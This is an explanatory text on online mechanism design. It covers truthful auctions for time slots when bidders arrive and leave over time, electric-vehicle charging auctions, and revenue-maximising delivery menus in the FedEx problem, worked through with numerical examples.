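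Both tricks are risky because buyers have to guess who will turn up later. If buyer 3 had valued a cone at 95, buyer 1 would not have got one after bidding 61, and would have gained only 5 by arriving late and bidding 100.

Jane can fix this by giving the cones to the same people and charging them their critical values. Buyer 1 gets a cone with any bid above 60, since a bid above 80 wins in hour 1 and one between 60 and 80 wins in hour 2. Buyer 1's critical value is therefore 60, and buyer 1 gains 40 by being honest. Buyer 2 also pays 60, so Jane collects 120 in total instead of 140.

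To find what a buyer pays, Jane can rerun the auction without that buyer and take the lowest winning bid during the buyer's stay. Without buyer 1, the winning bids are 80 and 60. Jane hands over the first cone before she knows that the second winning bid will be 60, so she has to collect the payment when the buyer leaves. Friedman and Parkes point out that in some other designs, customers might not learn what they owe until long after they have gone home, because their visit can affect service to others for some time.

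### Which rules can be truthful

Jane's second auction is an example of a general result by Hajiaghayi and colleagues. They assume that a bidder can claim any value, but that the arrival and departure times it claims must fall within its window, the period between its real arrival and departure.

Under these restrictions, some payment rule makes an allocation rule truthful if and only if the allocation rule is monotone, meaning that a winner still wins if it raises its bid, arrives earlier or leaves later. As stated here, the result ignores exact ties and covers only rules that do not use lotteries, never make an honest bidder worse off, and neither charge nor pay losers.

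There is an equivalent condition on prices. With the other reports fixed, let P(a, d) be the critical value of a bidder who arrives at a and departs at d. This price must not depend on the bidder's own value, and it must never fall when the window shrinks:

**P(a, d) ≤ P(a′, d′)** whenever a ≤ a′ and d′ ≤ d.

Buyer 1's prices in Jane's second auction satisfy this condition.

| Window buyer 1 reports | Price |
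|---|---|
| Hours 1 and 2 | 60 |
| Hour 1 only | 80 |
| Hour 2 only | 60 |

Under a monotone rule, a bidder can't lower its price by reporting a narrower window. If a narrow window had a price of 50 and a wider one a price of 70, a bidder with a value of 60 would win with the narrow window and lose with the wide one, so the rule would not be monotone. Any slot the bidder wins in the narrower window also falls within its true one, so the slot is worth just as much. By the price test, honesty is then the bidder's best choice, so monotone rules can be truthful.

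For the other direction, a truthful rule must be monotone in value and charge critical values. If a bidder with a wide window loses while a bidder with a narrower window and a lower value wins, the price of the narrower window is below the losing bidder's value. The losing bidder gets nothing by being honest but would profit by shrinking its window, so the rule is not truthful. This half of the argument follows Parkes. The original proof relies on a bidder stretching its window, which the model forbids.

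Hajiaghayi and colleagues also state the result for rules that use lotteries, but for those rules monotonicity is sufficient, not necessary. Suppose Jane lets patient buyers choose between a free 50% chance of a cone and a certain cone for 10, while impatient buyers can only buy the certain cone. Nobody gains by hiding their patience, because patient buyers have every option that impatient ones have. Yet a patient buyer with a value of 15 prefers the free chance, which is worth 7.5, to buying the certain cone for a gain of 5. This buyer gets a cone half the time, while an impatient buyer with a value of 14 always gets one.

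The price condition is looser than the ferry company's. A seller of time slots can let prices rise and fall, as long as each buyer pays the lowest price during its stay. Patient buyers may then pay less than impatient ones for the same slot.

### How much value the greedy auction achieves

Jane's greedy allocation rule gives each hour's item to the highest bidder still waiting, regardless of what bids may come later. The rule is monotone because a losing bidder has no effect on who wins, so if it lowers its bid or shortens its stay, it faces the same winners and loses again. The greedy auction is therefore truthful with critical-value payments.

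The greedy auction can still waste capacity. Suppose one bidder values a slot at 100 and can use either of two hours, while another values it at 99 and can use only hour 1. The auction gives hour 1 to the higher bidder. The other bidder leaves, hour 2 goes unused, and the total value is 100 instead of 199.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that the result is never worse than half the best possible. In their terms, the auction is 2-competitive, because a seller with full knowledge of the future could achieve at most twice as much value. Their proof assigns the value of each bidder served in the best schedule to a winner of the greedy auction:

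- If the greedy auction also serves the bidder, assign the bidder's value to itself.
- If it does not, look at the hour in which the best schedule serves that bidder. The bidder was present and still waiting, so the greedy auction must have sold the hour to somebody with at least as high a value. Assign the value to that winner.

Each greedy winner is assigned at most two values from the best schedule, its own and that of the bidder the best schedule places in the hour it won. Neither exceeds the winner's own value, so the best schedule is worth at most twice the greedy one. In the example, the patient bidder is assigned its own 100 and the other bidder's 99.

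The same bound holds if the seller has several identical slots each hour. If jobs can start at any moment and each needs an uninterrupted hour, the seller must sometimes stop one job to make room for a much more valuable one. Hajiaghayi and colleagues protect jobs that are nearly finished by multiplying a running job's value by 2^δ once it has run for a fraction δ of its hour. They prove that this auction is 5-competitive. *Models for Truthful Online Double Auctions* (Bredin and Parkes, 2012) covers markets where sellers also come and go, and gives a general method for designing auctions in which nobody gains by misreporting their arrival, length of stay or value.

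None of these bounds guarantees the seller's revenue. Suppose that, in each of n consecutive hours, a new bidder arrives who values a slot at 2 and can use that hour or the next. Two other bidders value a slot at 1. One can use only the first hour, and the other can use only the hour after the last of the n arrivals. The greedy auction serves each bidder with a value of 2 on arrival. The first pays 1 to beat the bidder with a value of 1, but the rest pay nothing because they face no competition. An auctioneer who knew all the bids in advance could charge each of the n bidders 1, the loss its presence causes the others. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that no truthful rule without lotteries can guarantee a fixed share of this revenue if it treats all bidders who can use only one hour alike. With lotteries, the guaranteed share shrinks only with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest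 and lowest values.

### Why no truthful rule guarantees more than half

No truthful allocation rule without lotteries can improve on the greedy auction's guarantee. The following is a simplified version of the proof by Hajiaghayi and colleagues.

Suppose a rule guarantees at least 1/1.9, or about 53%, of the best possible total value. Bidders A and B each value a slot at 100 and can use either hour 1 or hour 2. A third bidder then arrives in hour 2, can use only that hour and values it at 10,000. The seller must give this bidder hour 2 to keep the guarantee, so A or B, say B, gets nothing.

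Now suppose B claims that it has to leave after hour 1. During that hour, the seller does not know whether anyone else is coming. If nobody does, the best schedule serves B first and A second, for a total of 200. Serving only A would achieve half of that and break the guarantee, so the seller has to give B hour 1. The seller would have to do the same for any bid by B above 90, because 100/(100 + 90) is exactly 1/1.9. B therefore pays at most 90 and gains at least 10 by lying, so the rule is not truthful. The same argument works for any factor below 2.

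A seller can do somewhat better if the auction doesn't have to be truthful. Parkes mentions an online rule that guarantees 1/1.618, or about 62%, of the best value, but it is not monotone. Requiring truthfulness therefore lowers the worst-case guarantee from about 62% to 50%.

### If bidders can overstate their departure

The greedy auction relies on bidders being unable to overstate how long they will stay. Suppose buyer 1 is a tourist who has to leave after hour 1. If she is honest, she pays 80 for her cone. If she claims she will stay for hour 2, she still gets the cone in hour 1 but pays only 60.

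No change to the allocation or payments can solve this in general. Parkes proves that if bidders can overstate their departure freely, no truthful rule without lotteries can guarantee any fixed share of the best value, however small. Ron Lavi and Noam Nisan proved a similar result earlier for items that expire.

The proof uses a day of M hours and a bidder who arrives in hour 1. Given the other bids, let S be the price for a bidder who can use only hour 1, and L the price for one who can use any hour. S is finite because the seller has to serve a bidder who can use only hour 1 if that bidder's value is high enough.

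An all-day bidder with a value above S must get hour 1. If the seller made this bidder wait, a new bidder might arrive in every later hour who could use only that hour and had a far higher value than anyone before. The seller would have to serve all of these new bidders to keep its guarantee, since any of them might be the last. The all-day bidder would then get nothing, although it could have bought hour 1 for S by claiming that it would leave early.

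The all-day price L also cannot be below S. Otherwise, a bidder who has to leave after hour 1 and values a slot at more than S would claim to be free all day, still get hour 1 and pay only L.

All-day bidders can therefore win only hour 1, and only if their value is above S. Since only one bidder can have that hour, if M bidders with values of around 100 are all free all day, the seller serves one of them and leaves M − 1 hours empty. The total value is then about 100 instead of 100M.

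When bidders report their departures honestly, L can be lower than S. Bidders with values between the two then win later hours, as buyer 2 does in Jane's auction. The seller needs to give patient bidders this discount to fill the later hours, but cannot offer it if impatient bidders can claim it too.

### Enforcing honest departures

The auction can prevent such claims by requiring bidders to be present for their whole reported stay, as Parkes suggests for café WiFi. This is easier in the greedy auction, which uses departure times to set prices but not to choose winners. Jane does not need to ask buyers when they plan to leave. She can charge the tourist 80 for the first cone and refund 20 if the tourist is still there in hour 2.

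This makes lying less attractive, but still possible. A tourist who would rather leave may stay for another hour to collect 20. By the price test, leaving when she wants to is her best choice only if she would pay at least as much to avoid the extra hour as she would save by staying. A café may find it even harder to ensure that customers are really there. If the hub only checks whether a device is connected, a customer can go home and leave an old phone with a friend.

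Sellers have less reason to worry about bidders who claim to arrive earlier than they do, since most cannot make that claim. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also note that the greedy auction would stay truthful even if they could. A bidder wins the first hour in which its bid is high enough, so claiming an earlier arrival can only make it win, and pay for, an hour before it is there.

The other way to enforce honest departures is to withhold the benefit, as the carrier did when it held every Thursday parcel until Thursday. The operator of a shared computer can run a job whenever there is room and keep the output until the reported departure. The operator can still use every hour of processor time, so the impossibility proof does not apply. Jane cannot do this because her cones would melt, and a café cannot because customers benefit from WiFi as they use it.

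Parkes finds that the seller must not deliver before the earliest departure the bidder could have reported without paying more. In practice, the seller usually has to wait until the reported departure, because it does not know whether a later hour will be cheaper. It can deliver sooner only if the price has already reached its minimum.

A computing service that controls its output can credibly withhold results until the reported deadline, but this makes honest users wait too. The model assumes that a result is worth the same at any time before the deadline, whereas most people want a finished result straight away. An operator may therefore be tempted to release results early to users who ask. If it does this routinely, everyone can safely claim a late deadline.

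### Electric cars and the need for several units

The greedy auction also depends on each bidder wanting only one slot, but owners of electric cars usually want several hours of charging. The first hour tends to be worth the most because they are more likely to need that electricity. *Online Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging* (Gerding, Robu and colleagues, 2011) studies hybrid cars in a neighbourhood where the local grid can charge only a few at a time. It shows that no payment rule can make greedy allocation truthful in this setting.

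Their example has three cars and one unit of electricity per hour.

| Car | Available | Value of first unit | Value of second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hours 1 and 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | Hour 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Hour 2 | 2 | 0 |

Greedy allocation gives both units to car 1, since 10 beats 5 in hour 1 and 4 beats 2 in hour 2. To keep other possible bidders honest, the auction must charge at least 7 for both units, the sum of the bids that car 1 beats. It also cannot charge more than 2 for a single unit, because a car that valued one unit at slightly over 2 would win it in hour 2 and lose money at a higher price. But at these prices, the owner of car 1 would rather have one unit, for a gain of at least 10 − 2 = 8, than two, for a gain of at most 14 − 7 = 7. The owner can get just one by asking for only one unit and claiming that it is worth 3.

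The underlying problem is that greedy allocation is no longer monotone. When car 1's owner reports values of 10 and 4, the high value for the first unit wins the contested hour 1, and the low value for the second unit is then enough to win the quiet hour. If the owner instead reports 4.5 and 4.5, car 1 loses hour 1 to car 2 and gets only one unit, even though its reported value for a second unit has gone up.

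Robu, Gerding and colleagues (2013), in *An Online Mechanism for Multi-Unit Demand*, relate this to weak monotonicity, a condition every truthful rule must satisfy. If a bidder wins extra units by changing its report, its new reported value for those units must be at least as high as its old one. Greedy allocation violates this condition because car 1 gains a second unit by changing its reported values from 4.5 and 4.5 to 10 and 4, which lowers its reported value for that unit.

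### Leaving some electricity unsold

Gerding and colleagues repair the auction by cancelling some of the units that greedy allocation assigns. For each car, the auctioneer reruns the market without it and records the lowest winning bid in each hour of its stay. These bids, sorted from lowest to highest, are the prices of the car's first unit, second unit and so on. Car 1 faces prices of 2 and 5. It keeps one unit because its bid of 10 for the first is above 2, but loses the other because its bid of 4 for the second is below 5. Car 3 does not get the cancelled unit, because it bid less than its price of 4, which is the bid from car 1 that beat it. The electricity goes back to the grid for other uses.

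This restores truthfulness because an owner's reported values do not affect the prices. The prices rise with each unit and the values fall, so the owner wants to buy units until the next price exceeds the next value. The auction gives the car exactly that number. Shortening the stay does not help either, because it removes bids from the sorted list, which cannot lower the price of any unit. For example, if the list is 0, 2 and 5, removing the 2 raises the price of the second unit from 2 to 5.

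Owners can plug in late or unplug early, but they can't easily claim a longer stay, because the car must be there to charge and the charger records when it is plugged in and unplugged. Like the tourist, an owner could still leave a car plugged in for longer than they want if the saving were worth the inconvenience.

The auctioneer can cancel a unit either immediately, by not supplying it, or when the car leaves, by discharging it from the battery. To compare the two methods, suppose cars 1 and 3 stay for a third hour, when one more unit is available.

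| | Immediate cancellation | Cancellation at departure |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Car 1 | Car 1 |
| Hour 2 | Unsold | Car 1 |
| Hour 3 | Car 1 | Car 3 |
| Car 1 pays | 2 | 2 |
| Total value | 14 | 16 |

By the end of hour 3, car 1's prices are 0, 2 and 5, so it can keep two units. Immediate cancellation has already wasted a unit by then, because in hour 2 the price of a second unit was still 5. If the auctioneer waits until departure, it doesn't have to cancel any units.

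Discharging a battery quickly may not be practical, and an owner could drive away before it happens. Robu and colleagues point out that the owner would then have to pay more for the extra units than they are worth to the owner. This deters owners only if the auctioneer can still collect the payment.

Robu and colleagues extend the auction to cars that can take several units in the same hour, and find that a faster charger can lower the total value. Suppose there are two units in hour 1 and one in hour 2. Car 1 is there for both hours and values its first three units at 10, 8 and 3. Car 2 is there only in hour 1 and values one unit at 7, and car 3 is there only in hour 2 and values one unit at 1. If car 1 can take only one unit per hour, it gets two units and car 2 gets one, for a total value of 25. If car 1 can take two units at once, it gets both units in hour 1 and car 2 gets none. Car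 1 then outbids car 3 in hour 2, but the auctioneer cancels that third unit because its price of 7 is more than the 3 that car 1 values it at. The total falls to 18. Car 1 gets two units and its owner pays 1 in both cases, so the owner does not gain by hiding the faster charger.

In the worst case, an auctioneer that cancels units immediately may have to cancel a share of one car's units that approaches 100% as the number of units the car wants grows. Cancelling at departure never wastes more units than cancelling immediately, but Robu and colleagues report that it can still waste half of them.

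### Simulated neighbourhoods

Simulations suggest that cancellations would usually be much rarer. Gerding and colleagues used data from a trial in Coventry and Birmingham that lent 25 electric cars to members of the public in December 2009. The data provided realistic plug-in times, departure times and driving distances, which averaged 23 miles a day. Each unit's value was the owner's expected saving on petrol.

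They simulated neighbourhoods of 30 and 200 homes over a single day, with only enough spare capacity for a couple of cars to charge at once in the smaller one and up to 16 in the larger. They compared the auction with a fixed price, random allocation, and a scheduling method that gives priority to high values and early departures but would not be truthful. For the fixed price, they tried every price in steps of a penny and used the best.

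| Result | Cancellation auction |
|---|---|
| Share of the best total value | At least 95% |
| Advantage over the best fixed price, 30 homes | Up to almost 10% |
| Advantage over the best fixed price, 200 homes | Up to 5% |
| Units cancelled, if at departure | Usually 1–2%, always under 10% |

In the smaller neighbourhood, the auction could save each owner at least £1 a day in fuel with up to 14 electric cars, compared with up to 10 under random allocation. Cancellations were most common when about a fifth of homes had an electric car. With more cars than that, few cars won more than one unit, so there was less to cancel.

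Calculating the best schedule was too slow for more than 30 cars, so results for larger numbers of cars use the non-truthful scheduling method as the benchmark. Immediate cancellation was slower still, because working out one car's prices requires rerunning the market for many combinations of other cars, and most of its results stop at 15 cars. The simulations also assume that everybody is honest, even under the scheduling method, so they measure how much value is lost by making the auction truthful, but not how much would be lost under the scheduling method if owners lied.

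The auction's advantage over a fixed price is similar to the 3–10% that Friedman and Parkes estimated for café WiFi. In both cases, the seller needs to know demand well to choose the best fixed price. The auction would have a larger advantage over a badly chosen price, since it adjusts prices without a forecast.

### Learning a price from earlier bidders

Sellers can also learn from the bids they receive, but this gives bidders another reason to change their arrival time. A well-known strategy for a seller with one item that can be sold at any hour is to watch about the first 37% of bidders without selling, then sell to the next bidder who beats the highest bid so far, charging the amount of that earlier bid. This works well if bidders arrive in random order and leave at once, but Parkes shows that it is not truthful if they can wait.

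In his example, six bidders will arrive and the seller watches the first two bids. Bidder 1 arrives in period 1 with a value of 6, bidder 2 in period 3 with a value of 2, bidder 3 in period 4 with a value of 4, and bidder 4 in period 6 with a value of 8. If they are honest, the price is 6 and bidder 4 wins. But if bidder 1 waits until period 5, the first two bids are 2 and 4, and bidder 1 wins at a price of 4, gaining 2.

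Parkes solves this by adding a step at the end of the watching period, when the seller offers the item to the highest bidder so far, if that bidder is still present, at the second-highest bid. Bidder 1 can then report its true arrival in period 1 and buy the item for 2 once bidder 2's bid comes in, for a gain of 4.

Balkanski, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2023), in *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions*, give the seller a prediction of the highest value, perhaps from past sales, which may be badly wrong. Their auction has three phases. Suppose there are 100 bidders and the seller has moderate confidence in the prediction:

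1. The seller waits until 25 bidders have left and records their values.
2. Until 50 more have left, it offers the item at the predicted highest value, or at the highest value among departed bidders if that is higher.
3. If nobody accepts, it offers the item to the remaining bidders at the highest value among those who have left.

If the prediction is correct, the seller earns at least half the highest value on average, because the bidder with that value has a 50% chance of leaving in the second phase and would then pay the full predicted price. If the prediction is wrong, the seller still averages about 19% of the second-highest value. More generally, a seller who uses a share α of departures to test the prediction earns at least α times the highest value when it is correct, and (1 − α²)/4 times the second-highest value whatever the prediction. With α = 0, the seller ignores the prediction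 and is guaranteed 25% of the second-highest value. These figures assume that values are randomly distributed among the bidders' windows.

The drop in price between the second and third phases could tempt bidders to wait. To prevent this, the auction charges the lower price to a bidder who accepted the higher one, but only if that bidder is still there when the third phase begins and could have won at the lower price by waiting. If a rival would have taken the item in the meantime, the bidder pays the higher price.

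Balkanski and colleagues also have the seller keep the item until the winner's reported departure. Bidders can report any departure time, but those who overstate it receive the item too late to use it. The seller can do this because it has a single item that keeps its value, whereas a WiFi seller can't hold back an hour of access without wasting it.

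## Delivery deadlines that customers can misstate

If a seller holds every item until the buyer's reported departure, buyers have no reason to report a departure later than their true one. They may still want to report an earlier one, especially if the seller is trying to maximise revenue and the customers who can wait are also those who would pay most. *The FedEx Problem* (Fiat, Goldner and colleagues, 2020) works out the prices that maximise such a seller's revenue.

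In the model, a customer has a parcel, a value v for getting it delivered and a deadline between 1 and n days away. If the parcel arrives in time at a price of p, the customer gains v − p. If it arrives late, the customer loses p. The carrier knows how common each combination of value and deadline is, but not which one a given customer has. It has no costs and unlimited capacity, so it refuses a parcel only to protect its revenue.

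Patient customers may have as much to spend as urgent ones. Fiat and colleagues give the example of surgical equipment for an operation in three weeks, compared with a last-minute birthday present. FedEx once quoted one of the researchers a higher price for a later delivery than for an earlier one, so she claimed an earlier deadline than she had.

### The only tempting lie

As with the parcels held until Thursday, customers gain nothing by overstating a deadline if the carrier never pays them and delivers on exactly the day they name. In the model, the carrier loses no revenue by following this policy. If a truthful mechanism sometimes delivers early, the carrier can delay those parcels until the reported deadline without making honest customers worse off or lying more attractive.

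Understating is different, because a parcel that arrives early is still useful. Let Uᵢ(v) be the gain of an honest customer with value v and a deadline of i days. The carrier has to satisfy

**Uᵢ(v) ≥ Uᵢ₋₁(v)** for every value v and every deadline i from 2 to n.

Comparing neighbouring deadlines is enough. If three-day customers do at least as well as two-day customers, and two-day customers do at least as well as one-day customers, then three-day customers gain nothing by claiming a one-day deadline. Under this condition, customers also can't gain by lying about both deadline and value, because a customer who claims an earlier deadline still does best to report its true value.

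With ordinary prices, the condition means that the price must never rise with the deadline, as in the price test. The carrier can also sell a chance of delivery. If aᵢ(x) is the probability of delivery for a customer who reports value x and deadline i, then

Uᵢ(v) = ∫₀ᵛ aᵢ(x) dx,

provided that a customer with a value of zero gains nothing. For an ordinary price p, the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at p, and the integral is v − p for anyone who buys.

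### Separate prices of 4 and 10

Suppose the carrier has 100 urgent customers, who need next-day delivery, and 100 patient ones, who can wait two days.

| | Value 2 | Value 4 | Value 10 | Best separate price | Revenue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 0 | 90 | 10 | 4 | 400 |
| Patient | 60 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 400 |

If the carrier could see deadlines, it would charge these two prices and earn 800. When it can't, the 40 patient customers with a value of 10 say they are urgent and pay 4. The other 60 buy nothing, and revenue falls to 560.

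| Menu | From urgent customers | From patient customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 next-day, 10 two-day, if everyone were honest | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| The same prices when customers lie | 400 | 160 | 560 |
| 4 for either service | 400 | 160 | 560 |
| 10 for either service | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 next-day, 2 two-day | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 4 next-day; two-day for 4, or a 75% chance of it for 1.50 | 400 | 250 | 650 |

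Charging 4 for everything stops customers from misstating their deadlines but doesn't raise any money. Cutting the two-day price to 2 attracts the 60 low-value customers, but the carrier collects only 2 from patient customers who would have paid 4. The last menu avoids most of that loss.

### Selling a chance of delivery

A patient customer with a value of 10 can always pay 4 and gain 6. Suppose the carrier also offers delivery with probability x for 2x, the most a customer with a value of 2 would pay. The high-value customer would gain 10x − 2x = 8x from this offer, which is no more than 6 if x is at most 3/4. The carrier can therefore sell a 75% chance of delivery for 1.50 and still collect 4 from each high-value customer. Its revenue from patient customers is 60 × 1.50 + 40 × 4 = 250.

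If the carrier raises x above 3/4, it has to lower the price of guaranteed two-day delivery to 10 − 8x to keep high-value customers from switching. Its revenue from patient customers is then 60 × 2x + 40 × (10 − 8x) = 400 − 200x, which falls to 200 when x reaches 1. If x were below 3/4, the carrier could set a price above 4 for guaranteed two-day delivery, but high-value customers would then buy next-day delivery for 4.

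The menu is truthful whatever the mix of customers, so a carrier that misjudges demand loses revenue but still gets honest answers. The design relies on customers caring only about their average gain and, when indifferent between two options, choosing the one the carrier prefers. Small price cuts would break these ties.

A harder problem is that the carrier must refuse 15 of the 60 low-value parcels on average, even though it has room for them and their owners would pay 2. If it ships them anyway, the option with a 75% chance of delivery becomes a guarantee, and high-value customers will choose it too. Like a computing service that withholds finished results, the carrier must keep to a rule it will often be tempted to break.

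### Revenue curves and ironing

A revenue curve shows what the carrier earns at each price p from customers with a given deadline, which is p times the number of those customers whose value is at least p. For the patient customers, the curve rises to 200 at a price of 2, drops to 80 just above that price because 60 people stop buying, and rises to 400 at a price of 10.

Ironing replaces such a dip with a straight line. Here the line runs from 200 at a price of 2 to 400 at a price of 10, passing through 250 at a price of 4. The carrier can reach any point on the line by drawing the price at random. Charging 2 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4 gives an average price of 4 and average revenue of 3/4 × 200 + 1/4 × 400 = 250. A customer who values delivery at 2 buys only when the price is 2, so they have a 75% chance of delivery and pay 1.50 on average. A customer who values delivery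 at 10 buys at either price and pays 4 on average. These are the two options on the best menu.

If all customers were patient, the carrier would charge 10, since ironing never raises the highest point of a curve. A lottery helps here because the next-day price keeps the average two-day price down to 4, which falls in the dip. The economist Roger Myerson introduced ironing for auctions with several competing bidders. Fiat and colleagues need it even for a single customer, because that customer can choose between several delivery options.

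Ordinary prices are enough when the revenue curves have no dips. The technical condition, "declining marginal revenues", is that each curve bends downwards throughout. Suppose the urgent customers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 8 and the patient customers' from 0 to 20. The best separate prices are again 4 and 10, but the best menu is a single price of about 5.71 for both services. With 100 customers of each kind, this menu earns about 571, compared with 700 if the carrier could see deadlines. With three deadlines, the best menu may need one, two or three different prices.

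### Finding the best menu

The next-day price limits every later price, so the carrier must first work out how much each limit would cost it. Fiat and colleagues' method works backwards from the last deadline to find these costs, then forwards to set the prices. In *The menu complexity of “one-and-a-half-dimensional” mechanism design*, Saxena, Schvartzman and Weinberg describe the forward part as moving probability from one price to another.

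1. Draw the revenue curve for the last deadline, n. Iron it and find the price at its peak, rₙ.
2. Go back one day. For each price p, add the revenue from customers with deadline n − 1 to the height of the ironed curve from step 1, measured at p or at rₙ, whichever is lower. The result is the most the carrier can earn from both groups if it charges p for the earlier delivery. Iron this combined curve and find its peak, rₙ₋₁. Repeat until you reach deadline 1.
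3. Charge r₁ for next-day delivery.
4. For each later deadline i, start from the prices used for the previous deadline. If a price is at or above rᵢ, replace it with rᵢ. If it is lower and the combined curve for deadline i is not ironed there, keep it. If it falls in an ironed stretch between x and y, split its probability between x and y so that the average price stays the same.
5. Turn each day's random prices into a menu. Sort them from lowest to highest. The first option gives delivery only if the lowest price comes up, the second if either of the two lowest comes up, and so on. Each option costs the sum of the prices it covers, weighted by their probabilities.

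In the two-day example, the combined curve reaches 400 + 250 = 650 at a price of 4 and 100 + 400 = 500 at a price of 10, so next-day delivery costs 4. For two-day delivery, 4 lies in the ironed stretch from 2 to 10, so the method sets the price at 2 with probability 3/4 and at 10 with probability 1/4.

Another 12 customers can wait three days. Four have a value of 1, four a value of 3, one a value of 8 and three a value of 12. They are too few to change the earlier prices. Their ironed curve has corners at 1, 3, 8 and 12, so both two-day prices split again, the price of 2 into 1 and 3, and the price of 10 into 8 and 12. Each two-day price is halfway between the two prices it splits into.

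| Deadline | Random prices, with probabilities | Options on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 (always) | Certain delivery for 4 |
| 2 days | 2 (3/4), 10 (1/4) | 75% chance for 1.50; certain delivery for 4 |
| 3 days | 1 (3/8), 3 (3/8), 8 (1/8), 12 (1/8) | 37.5% for 0.375; 75% for 1.50; 87.5% for 2.50; certain delivery for 4 |

This menu earns 672. The best menu of ordinary prices, 4 for next-day delivery and 2 for either slower service, earns 616. Guaranteed delivery costs 4 whatever the deadline, so patient customers get no discount on it, but they have a wider choice of cheap, unreliable services.

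### How long the menu can become

Each price can split in two at every further deadline, so a menu with n deadlines has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 options. Saxena and colleagues prove that for every n there are customers for whom the best menu needs that many, which is 1,023 options for ten deadlines. Such cases require a wide range of values, because if values are whole numbers, a deadline cannot have more options than there are possible values.

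A carrier willing to give up a small share ε of its revenue needs far fewer options. Saxena and colleagues show that a number proportional to n²/ε is always enough, where n is the number of deadlines. Going from 10 to 20 deadlines quadruples this bound, while the worst case for the exact optimum rises from about a thousand options to about a million.

An ironed curve with few corners produces few prices, which keeps the menu short, because whenever a price splits, its probability moves to two of the curve's corners. Saxena and colleagues therefore approximate each curve with a small number of straight segments, chosen so that the carrier loses at most a share ε/n of its best revenue on each deadline. They also show that in some cases a carrier needs a number of options proportional to n² to get within about 1/n² of the best revenue.

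Researchers call problems like this "one-and-a-half-dimensional". The customer privately knows both the value of the delivery and its deadline, but the deadline only rules out late deliveries, and customers gain by lying about it in only one direction. Fully two-dimensional problems are much less orderly. Even with one buyer whose values for two items are independent, the best menu can contain infinitely many options.

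The limit of 2ⁿ − 1 also depends on all customers agreeing that faster delivery is at least as good as slower delivery. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Single-Minded Agents* (2020) considers internet packages, where one bundle may add a phone line and another cable television. Neither bundle is better for everybody, because some customers need the phone line and others need cable. The paper finds that the best menu can then be arbitrarily long, although ordinary prices are still best under declining marginal revenues.

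An intermediary between the seller and customers could make lotteries unnecessary. Ko and Munagala (2022), in *Optimal Price Discrimination for Randomized Mechanisms*, show that it can divide customers into groups so that the seller does best by offering each group a single price that everyone in it accepts. The seller earns the same as before, and customers get all the extra value. In the two-day example, revenue would stay at 650, while customers' total gain would rise from 300 to 330, because the 15 refused parcels, worth 2 each, would now be delivered. However, the intermediary must know customers' values and deadlines and tell the seller only part of this information.

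### When buyers also arrive over time

The FedEx model assumes unlimited capacity and no rivals. An airline, by contrast, has a fixed number of seats, so it cannot sell a seat today and still have it for someone who arrives tomorrow. Several models add this constraint and differ in what the seller can observe.

| Model | What the seller observes | What a buyer can misstate |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat and colleagues | No arrivals to observe | Value, deadline |
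| Pai and Vohra | None of the buyer's private facts | Value, arrival, deadline |
| Mierendorff | Arrival | Value, deadline |
| Deb and Pai | Arrival | Value, willingness to wait until the end |

In Pai and Vohra (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Auctions*, buyers can claim to arrive later or leave earlier than they really do, but not the reverse. The seller considers each buyer only at its reported deadline. It replaces the buyer's value v with a virtual value,

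J(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the share of such buyers with values up to v and f(v) is the density at v. The second term reflects the revenue the seller gives up on higher-value buyers by making it easier to win with a value of v. The seller then sells to the buyer with the highest virtual value among those about to leave, if it exceeds what the seller can expect to earn by keeping the item.

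Pai and Vohra show that, under a condition on how values are distributed, this rule gives buyers no reason to hide their arrival. Ensuring that buyers report their deadlines truthfully is harder. The rule does this if buyers with later deadlines are sufficiently less likely to have high values, but there is no simple formula for how large the difference must be. The guarantee in this model is also weaker than in the FedEx problem, because honesty is a buyer's best choice only on average and only if the others are honest.

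Mierendorff (2011), in *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design with Deadlines*, explains why deadlines cause problems even when they are unrelated to buyers' values. Suppose a seller has one item and one buyer arrives in each of two periods. If the first buyer cannot wait, the seller offers that buyer a fixed price; otherwise, the two buyers compete in an auction.

Take a first buyer with the highest possible value, 100, who will get the item either way and only wants to pay less. The best mechanism for observable deadlines gives these prices:

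| Distribution of both buyers' values from 0 to 100 | Price if urgent | Average price if patient |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Likelihood rises in proportion to value | 72.0 | 73.1 |

In the second case, a patient buyer saves about 1.1 on average by claiming to be urgent. The urgent price depends on what the seller expects to earn from the second buyer, while the patient price depends on the second buyer's actual value. The formula that turns this forgone revenue into a price is curved, so applying it to the average gives a lower price than averaging the prices. Mierendorff proves that the mechanism remains truthful if the virtual value J is a straight line or curves upwards, but not if it curves downwards. A seller maximizing total value would avoid this problem because it would charge an urgent buyer the second buyer's expected value and a patient buyer the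 second buyer's actual value, which are equal on average.

To restore honesty in the two-buyer case, the seller raises the fixed price in the first period and biases the later auction towards the first buyer. Mierendorff finds that doing some of both is always best, assuming that the profit from charging the first buyer a fixed price has no dips. Above a certain value, the first buyer is then certain to win and pays the same on average whatever its deadline. The seller could let such buyers buy immediately, and only buyers with lower values would have a reason to wait.

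Deb and Pai (2012), in *Ironing in Dynamic Revenue Management*, extend this to many periods and several units. One buyer arrives per period and is either impatient or willing to wait until the end. The seller posts prices for impatient buyers that are at least as high as they would be if it could observe patience. It then holds a final auction biased towards patient buyers, with the bias depending on when they arrived. In each period, the seller subtracts an amount from an impatient buyer's virtual value and adds the same amount to a patient buyer's. The amount has to be just large enough to stop a patient buyer with the highest possible value from claiming to be impatient.

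Calculating the result of an auction is harder with several bidders. In a standard auction, the seller can work out who wins from the bids and a few facts about how each bidder's values are distributed. *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanisms are not Locally-Implementable* (2020) uses a two-day FedEx auction to show that this information is not enough when deadlines are private.

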